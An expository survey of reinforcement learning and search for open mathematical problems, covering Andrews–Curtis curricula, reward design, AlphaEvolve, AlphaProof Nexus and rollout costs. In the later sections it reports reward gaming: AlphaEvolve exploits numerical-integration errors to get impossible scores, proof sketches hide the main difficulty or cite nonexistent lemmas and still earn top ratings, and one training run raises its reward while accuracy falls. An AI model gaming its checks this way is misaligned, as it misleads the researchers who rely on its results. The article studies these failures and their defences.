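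Carreras's searches give an idea of how much the humps differ. Of the six presentations of length 14 that Shehper and colleagues' greedy search failed to solve, one can be turned into AK(3) by substitutions without ever exceeding a length of 19. For two others, Carreras checked 13.5 million presentations and showed that any path of substitutions to AK(3), if one exists, must reach a length of at least 27. Elementary moves might avoid this limit, which applies only to substitutions. Still, a search that prefers short presentations would have to work through millions of them before trying one that long.

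### Practice problems of intermediate difficulty

A model can get better at a problem it never solves by practising on others, because all problems share the same weights. Suppose that *p* on some problem is one in a million. With groups of 8, only about one group in 125,000 is mixed. If practice on easier related problems raises *p* to one in a thousand, about one group in 125 is mixed, and the model can start to learn from the problem itself. The most useful practice problems require skills close to those the hard problem needs, and the model solves them some of the time, so their groups are usually mixed. A sequence of such problems is called a *curriculum*. Learning to solve each problem helps the model start solving the next, but a two-hump distribution lacks the problems of intermediate difficulty that this requires.

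For Rubik's cube, it is easy to build a series of increasingly difficult problems. Scrambling the solved cube with one turn, then two, then three produces positions that get gradually harder and always have a solution. Fagan and colleagues report that this method fails for Andrews–Curtis. Scrambling the trivial presentation produces cases that greedy search solves at once, and scrambling AK(3) produces cases that the algorithms reduce straight back to AK(3).

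They used the enumeration as one source of practice problems, under the name AC-19. They created another by rewriting presentations with automorphisms, which replace the generators throughout, for example by putting *xy* wherever *x* appears. If the original presentation has a solution, so does the rewritten one, because the same replacement can be applied to every step and a few moves added at the end. But the solution can be much harder to find, because short paths may now require the presentation to grow.

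Fagan and colleagues trained a second agent, the generator, to find the rewritings that add the most difficulty. Its reward was highest when greedy search failed to solve the rewritten presentation within 10,000 steps, and it also rose with the amount of growth during the search. Every output has a known solution, so a failure means the problem is hard rather than impossible. Applied to AC-19, the generator produced AC-1M, a set of 1,136,154 presentations of up to 30 letters.

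They also gave the solving agent substitutions as its moves and a new network, the Dual-Ring Transformer, which reads relators as rings.

| Reinforcement learning agent | Solved, out of 1,190 |
|---|---|
| Earlier agent, elementary moves | 457 |
| Substitutions, ordinary transformer | 562.6 |
| Substitutions, Dual-Ring Transformer | 588.2 |
| The same, with AC-1M as extra training data | 605.4 |
| The same, with AC-19 as extra training data | 607.2 |

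All rows except the first are averages over five runs. Changing the moves and the network added about 131 solutions, while the extra data added 17 to 19. The new moves may help so much partly because they shorten solutions. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent picks a suitable move 90% of the time and that a single bad move ruins the attempt. A 200-move solution then has a success probability of about 7 in 10 billion, while a solution of 14 substitutions, roughly the best agent's average, has 23%. The agent has many more substitutions to choose from at each step, so it may choose less well, but even at 70% per move, a 14-move solution would succeed about once in 150 attempts.

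The generator's harder problems helped no more than the plain enumeration did. They took less processor time to make, about 2,900 hours compared with 20,000 for the enumeration, but the generator needed AC-19 as its starting material. The reported results don't show whether the two sets together do better than either alone.

The solved counts are also weak evidence of how the agent would do on unfamiliar problems, because it trained on the 640 benchmark presentations that greedy search had already solved. In its best run it solved 610 of them, and it never solved any of the other 550. Including those 550 in training gave worse results than leaving them out. This would be expected if attempts on them almost never succeed, because failed attempts use up rollouts and provide nothing to learn from.

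Greedy search with better moves produced the more than 100 newly resolved counterexamples in this paper. Learning mostly improved the quality of solutions. Among hard presentations for which both methods needed at least 50 steps, greedy search found the shorter path in only two. Fagan and colleagues conclude that further progress will require learning and not just more search. They may be right, since ten times more search gained nothing, but search without learning still solves more of this benchmark.

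How the trainer chooses among practice problems matters as well. For AC-19 and AC-1M, Fagan and colleagues gave each presentation the weight

$$\frac{1 - s}{\sqrt{1+n}}, \qquad s = \frac{\text{number of times solved}}{n+5}$$

where *n* is now the number of times the agent has attempted it. After 20 attempts, a presentation that the agent has never solved has a weight of 0.22, one that it has solved ten times has 0.13, and one that it has always solved has 0.04. They describe this as a curriculum that focuses on the valley. Among presentations with equally many attempts, though, it favours the ones that the agent has never solved, whereas mixed groups are most common at *p* = 0.5. This is much safer when every problem in the pool has a solution. On a pool of open problems, the same rule would direct many attempts to questions that have no solution of the required kind.

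### When a ladder is possible

Shehper and colleagues are optimistic about ladders in general. They argue that every hard search problem in mathematics belongs to a family in which most problems are easy, and that a model can learn from the easier ones. The two-hump results weaken this argument, because Andrews–Curtis has a large family of related problems but almost none of intermediate difficulty unless somebody makes them.

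Making easier problems to train on requires a way to adjust their difficulty while ensuring that they have solutions. Reversing the solution process does this for Rubik's cube, and automorphisms do it to some extent for Andrews–Curtis. For a theorem, one can often try special cases, weaker statements or lemmas, and AlphaProof did this automatically when it trained on variants of its target problem. Fagan and colleagues note that formal theorem proving provides signals along the way, while Andrews–Curtis gives a reward only for a complete solution. But a variant is useful only if the model can sometimes solve it and if solving it requires some of the same ideas as the original problem. The model may learn nothing about a general conjecture from a special case that it can solve by routine calculation.

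Even with a good supply of practice problems, an agent may leave many problems unsolved, as it did with the 550 presentations. One possible reason is that the agent was tiny by current standards. Its network had two transformer blocks, and training took about 11 hours on a single graphics processor, so a much larger effort might solve more. Fagan and colleagues also sorted the 550 into 261 classes. The moves can turn any presentation in a class into any other, so solving one would solve the whole class.

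Another possible reason is that some of the 550 have no solution. According to *Andrews-Curtis groups* (2025), many people believe the conjecture is false. For a true counterexample, *p* is exactly zero, and practice can't raise it. As with the three Latin squares, failed searches can't prove that no solution exists, so a disproof needs a different type of argument. For example, if someone proved that the corresponding moves cannot simplify AK(3) inside some other group, AK(3) would have no solution and the conjecture would be false.

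A model that writes proofs could look for an argument of that type, so its chance of settling the question may have little to do with the move-by-move agent's. *AI-Driven Mathematical Discovery for the Andrews–Curtis Conjecture* (2025) found that language models that did well on competition problems failed on tasks related to the conjecture. Models have improved a great deal since. In December 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that every smooth four-dimensional space with the topology of a sphere is smoothly equivalent to the standard sphere. Any counterexample to Andrews–Curtis would have supplied a candidate counterexample to it. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, reports two proofs, one of them in Lean, that use tools from topology. The disproof doesn't decide the Andrews–Curtis conjecture,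 but it makes it more plausible that a model with broad mathematical training could settle a question that an agent choosing one move at a time cannot.

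## How the choice of reward changes what gets solved

In the Andrews–Curtis experiments, nearly all failed attempts at a hard presentation scored about the same, so the reward didn't show which had come closer to a solution. A *graded reward*, which ranks attempts by quality, can fix this for some problems. But there are usually several ways to grade attempts at a problem, and they favour different attempts.

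### One problem, four rewards

How many points can one choose from a 64-by-64 grid so that no three of them form an isosceles triangle? (Flat triangles count too, so no point may lie halfway between two others.) Before AlphaEvolve tried this problem, the largest known set had 110 points. Here are four possible rewards:

- **Pass or fail:** 1 for a valid set of more than 110 points, and 0 for anything else.
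- **Valid size:** the number of points, or 0 if the set contains a forbidden triangle.
- **Penalized size:** the number of points minus the number of forbidden triangles.
- **Opinion:** a language model's estimate of how promising the attempt is.

The first three give these scores to five imaginary attempts:

| Attempt | Pass or fail | Valid size | Penalized size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 points, no triangles | 0 | 70 | 70 |
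| 109 points, no triangles | 0 | 109 | 109 |
| 111 points, no triangles | 1 | 111 | 111 |
| 114 points, 3 triangles | 0 | 0 | 111 |
| 130 points, 60 triangles | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The pass-or-fail reward gives no help until an attempt beats the record. After that, it gives no reason to prefer 112 points to 111.

Using valid size as the reward lets a search climb from 70 points to 109, but the search does best by adding points to sets that are already valid. It can get stuck at a set with no room for another point, even if moving a few points would make room for two. The reward is also zero for the attempt with 114 points and 3 triangles, although deleting one point from each triangle would leave at least 111 points and no triangles, which would be a new record.

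Penalized size lets the search pass through invalid sets. A penalty of one point per triangle is safe because deleting one point from each triangle in a set with *s* points and *v* triangles leaves a valid set of at least *s* − *v* points. The highest possible score is therefore the size of the largest valid set, and any score above 110 guarantees a new record. With a penalty of only 0.1 per triangle, a score above 110 would no longer guarantee a record. Adding a point that creates nine triangles would still raise the score by 0.1, so the search would fill the grid with triangles.

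A reward based on a model's opinion could favour the set of 70 points if they follow a pattern that looks likely to extend. Only this one of the four rewards can credit a good idea before it produces a good set. But it can also reward a pattern that merely looks tidy, and no deletion argument shows that a highly rated set can be turned into a valid one.

### How AlphaEvolve uses a score

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) combines language models with automatic evaluators. The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator that runs programs and gives each a numerical score. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better-scoring programs and prompts a language model to write variations on them. The evaluator scores the variations, the best ones are added to the pool of programs, and the cycle repeats. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines using thousands of language model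 samples, whereas FunSearch, an earlier system, evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and used millions.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. They mostly used what they call search mode, in which each program is a search method. The program receives the best object found so far and a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and is scored on the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can then lead to millions of fast tests. Programs that explore broadly may do best at first, while programs that make fine adjustments may do best later.

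In the other mode, called generalizer mode, a program must produce a construction for any size, and its score is an average over many sizes. Georgiev and colleagues used this mode for Kakeya sets in a finite version of geometry, where coordinates are remainders modulo a prime. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. Because the score was an average over many large primes, formulas scored better than one-off objects. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction that works for every prime that is one more than a multiple of 4, slightly improving the best known bound. Another Google system, Deep Think, proved a formula for the construction's size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked it by hand.

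### What AlphaEvolve found, and how people scored it

The 67 problems came from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and some already had solutions. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several cases. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that in AlphaEvolve's first trials, on more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched or beat the best known solution on about 75% and set a new record on about 20%. Most of the 67 problems could be restated as finding an object with a good numerical score, so these results are weak evidence about mathematics in general.

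One improvement was to the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 592 to 593 by finding an arrangement of 593 spheres. The upper bound is 868, and as with Wei's hexagons, finding an arrangement cannot lower it.

On the isosceles triangle problem, AlphaEvolve found a set of 112 points after a few days. Earlier researchers had guessed that such a set existed but had failed to find one in many months of trying. Georgiev and colleagues had given AlphaEvolve the hint that the best sets were probably close to having fourfold symmetry, with axes that might not pass through the centre of the grid and most points near its edge. Without this hint, the score might not have been enough to lead AlphaEvolve to the set.

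Other problems depended on such help. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. AlphaEvolve could not improve the known bound for difference bases until it received code for a classical construction. On a problem about another kind of finite set, telling it only that a better construction existed led to much better results. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem was using it.

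They designed a different score for each problem. Four of them show the range:

| Task | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fit *n* squares into a unit square, with the largest total side length | Total side length, or minus infinity if the arrangement is invalid | Matched the best known for seven values of *n*, but not for some larger ones |
| Choose many numbers up to *N* so that, for any two of them, *ab* + 1 is divisible by a square above 1 | Share of numbers chosen, minus the number of pairs that break the rule | Found the conjectured best construction easily |
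| Place infinitely long cylinders of equal radius so that every two touch | Total squared error in the distances (lower is better) | Error of about 10⁻²³ for seven cylinders, but 0.003 for eight |
| Place $2^{k-2}+1$ points so that no *k* of them form a convex polygon | Number of such polygons (lower is better) | One polygon left, for every *k* up to 8 |

In the second task, the share is at most 1 and each bad pair subtracts 1 from the score, so only a valid set can score above zero. The penalty still ranks invalid sets, because a set with three bad pairs scores higher than one with thirty.

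Counting the pairs of cylinders that touch would usually give zero, however close the cylinders came, because cylinders placed at random almost never touch exactly. Georgiev and colleagues report that using distances instead made the search faster and more successful. It took two hours to reach an error small enough to serve as the starting point for a rigorous proof, while earlier researchers had needed about four months of computer time for one solution and one month for another.

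The convex polygons show that a nearly perfect score doesn't mean a solution is close. For *k* = 4, 5 and 6, mathematicians have proved that $2^{k-2}+1$ points always contain a convex polygon with *k* corners, so one polygon is the best possible score. AlphaEvolve got the same score for *k* = 7 and 8, where nobody knows whether zero is possible.

Several later systems use the same idea with simpler setups. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that keeps one best program, calls a language model once per round, and checks packings with an independent verifier. For $28, the script broke 10 records on Packomania, a website that tracks the best known packings. According to *The Little Scientist*, the open-source system CodeEvolve reportedly matched or beat AlphaEvolve on 5 of 9 problems.

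But even a graded reward gives a search no basis for choosing among passing attempts if they all get the same score. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) includes a test in which an evolutionary system tried to raise a bound on a constant from complex analysis, starting from a published value of 0.3554. The evaluator could have rewarded any higher value that came with a valid Lean certificate. Of the 103 programs it scored, 88 certified exactly 0.3554 and 15 failed. The language model made only cosmetic changes to the starting program and never tried to change the structure of the proof.

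### The average attempt or the best one

Standard reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its average reward. This makes sense for a model that will answer many questions, but it can make a new record less likely. For example, one policy for the triangle problem might always find 108 points, while another finds 90 points 99% of the time and 112 points the other 1%. The first policy has the higher average, 108 compared with 90.22, but never beats the old record of 110. The second is almost certain to beat it in a thousand attempts.

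Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who trained a model on one target problem at a time, used an objective that can favour the risky policy. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which builds on their method, writes it in a convenient form. For attempts from one starting point with reward $R$, it is

$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the policy's attempts and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective favours the best ones. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $J_\beta$ approaches the average reward, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the maximum.

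| $\beta$ | Steady policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (average) | 108 | 90.2 |
| 1 | 108 | 107.4 |
| 2 | 108 | 109.7 |
| Very large (maximum) | 108 | 112 |

During training, each rollout gets a weight proportional to $e^{\beta R}$. With $\beta = 1$, a set of 111 points weighs about 2.7 times as much as one of 110, and about 20 times as much as one of 108.

It is hard to find one value of $\beta$ that works throughout training. Early on, rewards differ a lot, and a large $\beta$ makes training unstable. Later, improvements become tiny, and a small $\beta$ gives all rollouts nearly the same weight. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore adjusted $\beta$ for each starting point. Their rule makes the weighting about as selective as keeping half of the rollouts with equal weights and discarding the rest.

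When the model starts from one of its earlier solutions, the rule for choosing which one also uses the best result each has led to so far, not the average. The rule adds a bonus for solutions the model has rarely tried to improve, so that the search doesn't keep returning to the same few.

In their most informative comparison, the model had to write a program that ran a calculation as fast as possible on a graphics chip. The best human program took 1,371 microseconds.

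| Training objective | Attempts start from | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the best, adjusted $\beta$ | Earlier solutions | 1,203 |
| Favour the best, fixed $\beta$ | Earlier solutions | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| No training | Earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Favour the best, adjusted $\beta$ | Nothing | 5,274 |
| Average reward | Nothing | 5,329 |
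| No training | Nothing | 5,352 |

Training for the average reward was only 4% better than not training, while favouring the best rollouts with an adjusted $\beta$ was 42% better. But the objective made almost no difference when every attempt started from scratch. These results come from one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might improve the weaker versions.

Their clearest success in mathematics was on Erdős's minimum overlap problem. The numbers from 1 to 2*n* are split into two sets of equal size, and for each *k* we count the pairs, one number from each set, whose difference is *k*. The goal is to find how small the largest count can be, as a multiple of *n*, when *n* is large. The best human construction gave an upper bound of 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.380924. Training on the problem lowered it to 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large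 as AlphaEvolve's. Training probably doesn't account for all of the gain, since 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training reached 0.380906. On another problem, an inequality where higher is better, the trained model reached 0.959, short of AlphaEvolve's 0.961.

In ordinary machine learning, a model that does well only on its training problems has failed. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that this failure to generalize doesn't matter when the only aim is to solve one unsolved problem.

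The method needs a graded reward. With a binary reward and success probability *p*, the average of $e^{\beta R}$ is $1 + p(e^\beta - 1)$, which rises with *p* for any positive $\beta$. So on a single problem, favouring the best attempt is the same as raising the average reward, and neither helps if no attempt succeeds. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call extending their method to sparse or binary rewards the most important next step.

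### Ranking unfinished proofs

Formal proofs pose this difficulty because Lean either accepts a complete proof or doesn't. A Lean user can leave gaps in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`, and Lean will still check the rest. A file with such gaps is a *proof sketch*. Lean can confirm that the parts of a sketch fit together, but it can't measure how close the sketch is to a complete proof. Counting the gaps wouldn't work either, because a sketch could move the entire problem into one unproved lemma.

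*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, gets a graded score anyway. In the full version, several language-model agents work on proof sketches in parallel and store them in a shared pool. Graders running on a cheaper language model compare seven sketches at a time and rank them by clarity, plausibility and originality. Under their instructions, a gap is acceptable if it leaves out a routine step but a serious fault if it leaves out the main idea. A sketch with routine gaps should rank above one with no gaps whose strategy leads nowhere.

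The system turns these rankings into Elo ratings, the type of rating used in chess. It estimates a strength $\lambda$ for each sketch, so that sketch A ranks above sketch B with probability $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$. The rating is

$$\text{Elo} = 1200 + 400\log_{10}\lambda$$

A lead of 400 points means a 91% chance of ranking higher, and a lead of 40 points means 56%. The agents work from the 64 highest-rated sketches. They favour the top ones but also give some attempts to sketches they have seldom tried.

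These ratings affect only where the system searches. A bad rating can waste computing power or lead the system to overlook a good idea, but it can't get an invalid proof accepted, because Lean still has to verify the final proof.

The benefit of the ratings is less clear. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a basic agent, without ratings or a shared pool, on the nine Erdős problems that the full system had solved. The basic agent solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones. This choice of problems should favour the full system, so the result is fairly strong evidence that the ratings were not essential. A single agent working from the rated pool did worse than the basic agent, so the pool may be useful mainly for coordinating several agents. The basic agent also got detailed feedback without ratings, because Lean's error messages identified what was wrong with each draft.

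The graders also gave some seriously flawed sketches their highest ratings. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches for a random sample of problems that the system had failed to solve. Many of these sketches put the core difficulty into a single unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, even though the agents had been told not to do this. Others relied on lemmas that the agent described as known results but that do not exist in the literature. The graders rated these sketches highest despite instructions that warned against hiding the main idea in a gap. The other sketches may have been even worse, but in that case a high rating shows only that a sketch was better than the others, not that it was close to a proof.

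### High scores for false solutions

Numerical verifiers can be wrong too. The first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried was to find a function that overlaps heavily with shifted copies of itself. The score is the smallest overlap over all shifts from 0 to 1, divided by the square of the function's total size. Mathematicians had proved that it cannot exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated its score by numerical integration. In every run, AlphaEvolve eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited errors in these estimates and got an impossibly high score. Numerical integration samples a function only at selected points, so a function with narrow spikes at those points can appear much larger than it is.

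The known limit of 0.411 made this error obvious. When no limit is known, a false improvement of 0.1% could easily pass for a discovery. On related problems, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only step functions with fixed-width steps, which are much easier to integrate reliably. AlphaEvolve still improved the known bounds.

They saw the same kind of cheating elsewhere, for example when a verifier checked only at selected points whether a function was positive. For one problem, they compared a fast verifier, which used rounded decimals and sometimes accepted false solutions, with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For the cylinders, they required every contact to lie inside a box with sides of length 100, because AlphaEvolve could otherwise have used nearly parallel cylinders to exploit rounding errors.

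A safer verifier can also exclude valid solutions. In one problem about points and lines, the verifier had to check whether each point lay exactly on a line, which can't be done with rounded decimals. Georgiev and colleagues therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made the check exact, but these restrictions rule out some arrangements, so the search could never find them.

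### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lean avoids numerical errors like these, but if a problem is misformalized, a valid proof can still answer the wrong question. In AlphaProof Nexus's work on Erdős problems 125 and 741(i), the word "density" was ambiguous. Problem 125 is about sums of two numbers, one that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and one that uses only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question is whether the set of all such sums has positive density.

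The *natural density* of a set is the limit of its share of the numbers from 1 to *N* as *N* grows, but this limit may not exist. For example, the numbers whose first digit is 1 make up one-ninth of the numbers up to 9,999 but about five-ninths of those up to 19,999, and the share keeps swinging between these values. The set therefore has no natural density, though its *lower density* is 1/9 and its *upper density* is 5/9. Whether it "has positive density" depends on the definition.

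AlphaProof Nexus first found proofs for both problems with "density" read as natural density. The wording later changed to lower density in problem 125 and upper density in problem 741(i), and the system solved the corrected versions too. The original wording was as much at fault as the Lean version, so even a careful translator could have chosen natural density.

Errors in formal statements are likely to be more common among solved statements than among all statements, because an error can make a hard problem easy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 formal statements contain an error that makes them easy, and a system solves all 20 and 3% of the rest. It would then have about 49 accepted proofs, and about two in five would prove the wrong statement.

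Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts compare each solved Erdős statement with the original question. For conjectures about integer sequences, which a language model had translated into Lean, they made the agent first prove that the formal definition gave the sequence's correct opening terms. This check catches a wrongly defined sequence, but not a mistake in translating the rest of the conjecture.

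Sometimes only the person who posed a problem can settle what it means. The agent solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that it worked.

### More guidance, more room for error

If the reward is a pass-or-fail check by Lean, little can go wrong except an error in the statement itself, but the search gets no guidance until an attempt passes. A numerical score can guide a search that has not yet succeeded, provided that the evaluator's code is sound and any penalties are the right size. A model's assessment can guide a search even when nobody knows how to measure progress, but a sketch can then earn a high reward by looking convincing.

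Much of this risk goes away if one reward guides the search and a stricter check determines what is accepted. In AlphaProof Nexus, ratings guide the search and Lean checks the proofs. For the kissing number result, the score allowed tiny overlaps between spheres, and a mathematical argument then showed how to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one.

A strict final check gives less protection when the guiding reward also trains the model, because errors in the reward change the model. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A final check could have rejected the wrong answers, but the model would still have become worse at finding right ones. Verma recommends giving partial credit when the reward stays at zero, then making the other rewards depend on correctness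 once the model starts to exploit them. The order matters because the more the rewards depend on correctness, the less a model can learn from a problem it has never solved.

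## The cost of attempts during training

Whatever the reward, somebody pays for every attempt, including those from which the model learns nothing. Suppose that generating a rollout costs *g*, checking it costs *c*, and each rollout succeeds with probability *p*. If attempts are independent and the model doesn't change, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so its expected cost is

$$\frac{g + c}{p}$$

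Here are two imaginary problems, one that only an expert can check and one with an automatic check:

| | Expert check | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Cost of generating a rollout | $5 | $0.50 |
| Cost of checking it | $200 | $0.01 |
| Expected number of attempts | 100 | 10,000 |
| Expected cost of the first success | $20,500 | $5,100 |

The model is a hundred times less likely to solve the second problem on any one attempt, but solving it costs a quarter as much, because expert checks add $20,000 to the cost of the first. Longer rollouts could remove this advantage: the two problems would cost the same if each rollout on the second cost $2.04, and at $5 per rollout the second would cost $50,100. A filter that rejected nine out of ten wrong attempts and no right ones before the expert checked them would cut the first problem's cost to about $2,700,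 not counting the cost of the filter.

One cent is a high estimate for the cost of an automatic check. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) limits Lean to 15 seconds per attempt. If a processor core rents for 5 cents an hour, a 15-second check costs about 0.02 cents.

The formula gives an average cost, and about one time in twenty the first success will cost more than three times that. A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows *p* for an open problem. If there is any chance that *p* is zero, the expected cost of a success is infinite, so anyone who attempts the problem needs a rule for giving up. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds such a rule into a system that writes Lean proofs. After each failure, the system estimates the chance of success and the cost of another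 attempt, then either continues or starts again with a new way of breaking the theorem into lemmas. On a set of Putnam problems, this cut costs by an average of 28.2% without reducing performance.

### How learning changes the sum

Training can raise *p*, which makes every later success cheaper. Suppose that training costs *F* and raises the success probability from $p_0$ to $p_1$ on *N* similar problems. It pays for itself if

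$$F < N\,(g+c)\left(\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{p_1}\right)$$

For the automatically checked problem above, raising *p* from 0.0001 to 0.001 would cut the expected cost from $5,100 to $510, saving $4,590 on one problem or $4.59 million on a thousand similar problems. Expensive training therefore makes the most sense when it helps with many problems, or when one solution is very valuable.

With a binary reward, training on a hard problem alone can't reduce the number of attempts needed to solve it for the first time. Reducing that number requires practice on other problems or a graded reward.

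Standard training uses a rare success for one update and then discards it, which is wasteful. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, keep the rollouts from recent steps and train a small network to choose which ones to reuse. The network scores each rollout on ten features, including its reward and its age. They report better results on six mathematical benchmarks. Reuse spreads the compute spent on a success over several updates, but it can't produce the first success.

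### How long an attempt should run

Trainers usually cap the number of tokens in a rollout. A lower cap makes each attempt cheaper but also makes it less likely to succeed. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe this trade-off with a single ratio, the *relative budget*:

$$\xi = \frac{H}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

Here *H* is the cap and *T* is the number of tokens the model generates before it first reaches a correct solution. If the model needs 4,000 tokens on average and the cap is 6,000, then *ξ* is 1.5.

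In one version of the theory, a solution requires a fixed number of insights, which arrive at random but at a steady average rate. For a problem that needs five insights, the share of attempts that succeed within the cap works out as follows:

| Relative budget | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 1.5 | 87% |
| 2 | 97% |

Halving the cap from 0.5 to 0.25 makes success about 12 times less likely. Most attempts run until they hit the cap, so halving it also roughly halves the cost of an attempt. Each success therefore costs about six times as much.

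Wachi and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the deficient regime, *ξ* is far below 1, and successes are so rare that the number of rollouts needed for learning grows without limit. In the balanced regime, *ξ* is near 1, and each rollout contributes most because successes are common enough to learn from and the model still has plenty of room to improve. In the ample regime, *ξ* is far above 1, and the model still learns reliably, but each round of training takes more rollouts and brings a smaller improvement. A fixed cap tends to become less restrictive during training, because the model gets faster and *T* falls.

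In the insight model, the best relative budget *ξ* is between 1.0 and 1.4. In experiments on models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters, Wachi and colleagues found an optimum between 1.5 and 2.0. They attribute the difference to the long tail of slow solutions that real models produce. When they trained two of the models with GRPO under different caps, accuracy rose steeply as *ξ* approached 1 and levelled off beyond about 1.5. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to contest questions, so this range may not hold for research problems.

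To make the mathematics manageable, Wachi and colleagues also replace the usual pass-or-fail reward with a continuous proxy, max(0, *H* − *T*), which is higher for faster solutions. At a relative budget of 2, nearly every attempt on the five-insight problem succeeds, but the rewards still vary because some attempts finish sooner. With a pass-or-fail reward at that budget, a group of 8 would contain both passes and failures only about a fifth of the time. Pass-or-fail rewards would vary most when half of the attempts succeed, which happens at a relative budget of a little over 0.9. Wachi and colleagues describe extending the theory to pass-or-fail rewards as a key open problem.

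They also leave out every problem for which the average of *T* is infinite. An attempt that would never reach a solution counts as infinitely long, so the theory can help a trainer set the cap for problems the model can solve, but it can't make the model able to solve others.

### Caps and long solutions

A rollout that hits the cap before giving an answer gets zero reward, even if its reasoning was correct up to that point, because the verifier has nothing to check. If a problem's shortest solution is longer than the cap, every attempt gets zero reward and *p* is zero, however capable the model is. Raising the cap solves this, but training then takes more compute because failed attempts can also be very long.

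Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, tried to keep the token cap low without losing the reward. They put three problems in one prompt and gave the model 8,000 tokens to solve them in order. The accuracy reward is the number of correct answers divided by three, and answers completed before the cutoff still count. If four rollouts run out of tokens after giving 0, 1, 2 and 1 correct answers, their rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which still distinguish better attempts from worse ones. The divisor stays at three, so the model gains nothing by skipping a hard problem. If it uses too many tokens on one problem, it may run out before answering the next, which encourages short reasoning without a separate penalty for length.

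Yang and colleagues compared this with ordinary GRPO on single problems with a cap of 32,000 tokens. The number of tokens per training step fell by 82% for a model with 4 billion parameters, from 975,464 to 174,957, and by 79% for one with 8 billion, from 793,832 to 165,788. During training, the larger model's accuracy reward rose from 0.142 to 0.509 and its average rollout shrank from 6,867 tokens to 5,034.

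These are savings per step, and the model may also learn less from a step with fewer tokens. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 75.3% before training to 77.7% after it for the smaller model, and from 68.8% to 69.7% for the larger one. They did not compare these results with models trained under the longer cap, so it is unknown how much accuracy the extra tokens would have gained.

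The method also fails if the model can't finish even the first problem within the cap. On the two benchmarks with the longest solutions, the smaller model initially used about 23,000 tokens per problem, nearly three times the training cap. After training, its accuracy was unchanged on one benchmark and fell from 53.3% to 50.0% on the other. That drop may reflect a single problem, so it is weak evidence of harm, but there is no sign that short training rollouts helped with the problems that need the longest solutions.

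Hu and colleagues raise a similar objection to fixed caps, arguing that aggressive truncation rewards a model for committing to its first guess. Their system, DUET, stops a rollout shortly after an answer appears in the required format. It also stops all but a random 5% of the rollouts that grow longer than about 80% of recent ones without an answer. Each rollout that continues gets 20 times the weight in the update, so on average slow solutions count as much as they would have without the early stopping. DUET still needs an upper limit, which was 3,072 tokens in the main experiments.

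### Moving rollouts to informative problems

A trainer can also save money by changing how many attempts each problem gets. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analyses two close relatives of GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards. It shows that the variance a problem adds to each training update is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of solving the problem. For large groups, the variance is also roughly proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of rollouts. Extra rollouts therefore reduce the variance most on problems that the model solves about half the time.

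For a fixed number of rollouts, the total variance is lowest when *n* is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A problem with *p* = 0.5 gets about 5 times as many rollouts as one with *p* = 0.01, and 50 times as many as one with *p* = 0.0001. Since *p* isn't known in advance, Nguyen and colleagues predict it from recent results on the same problem and on similar ones.

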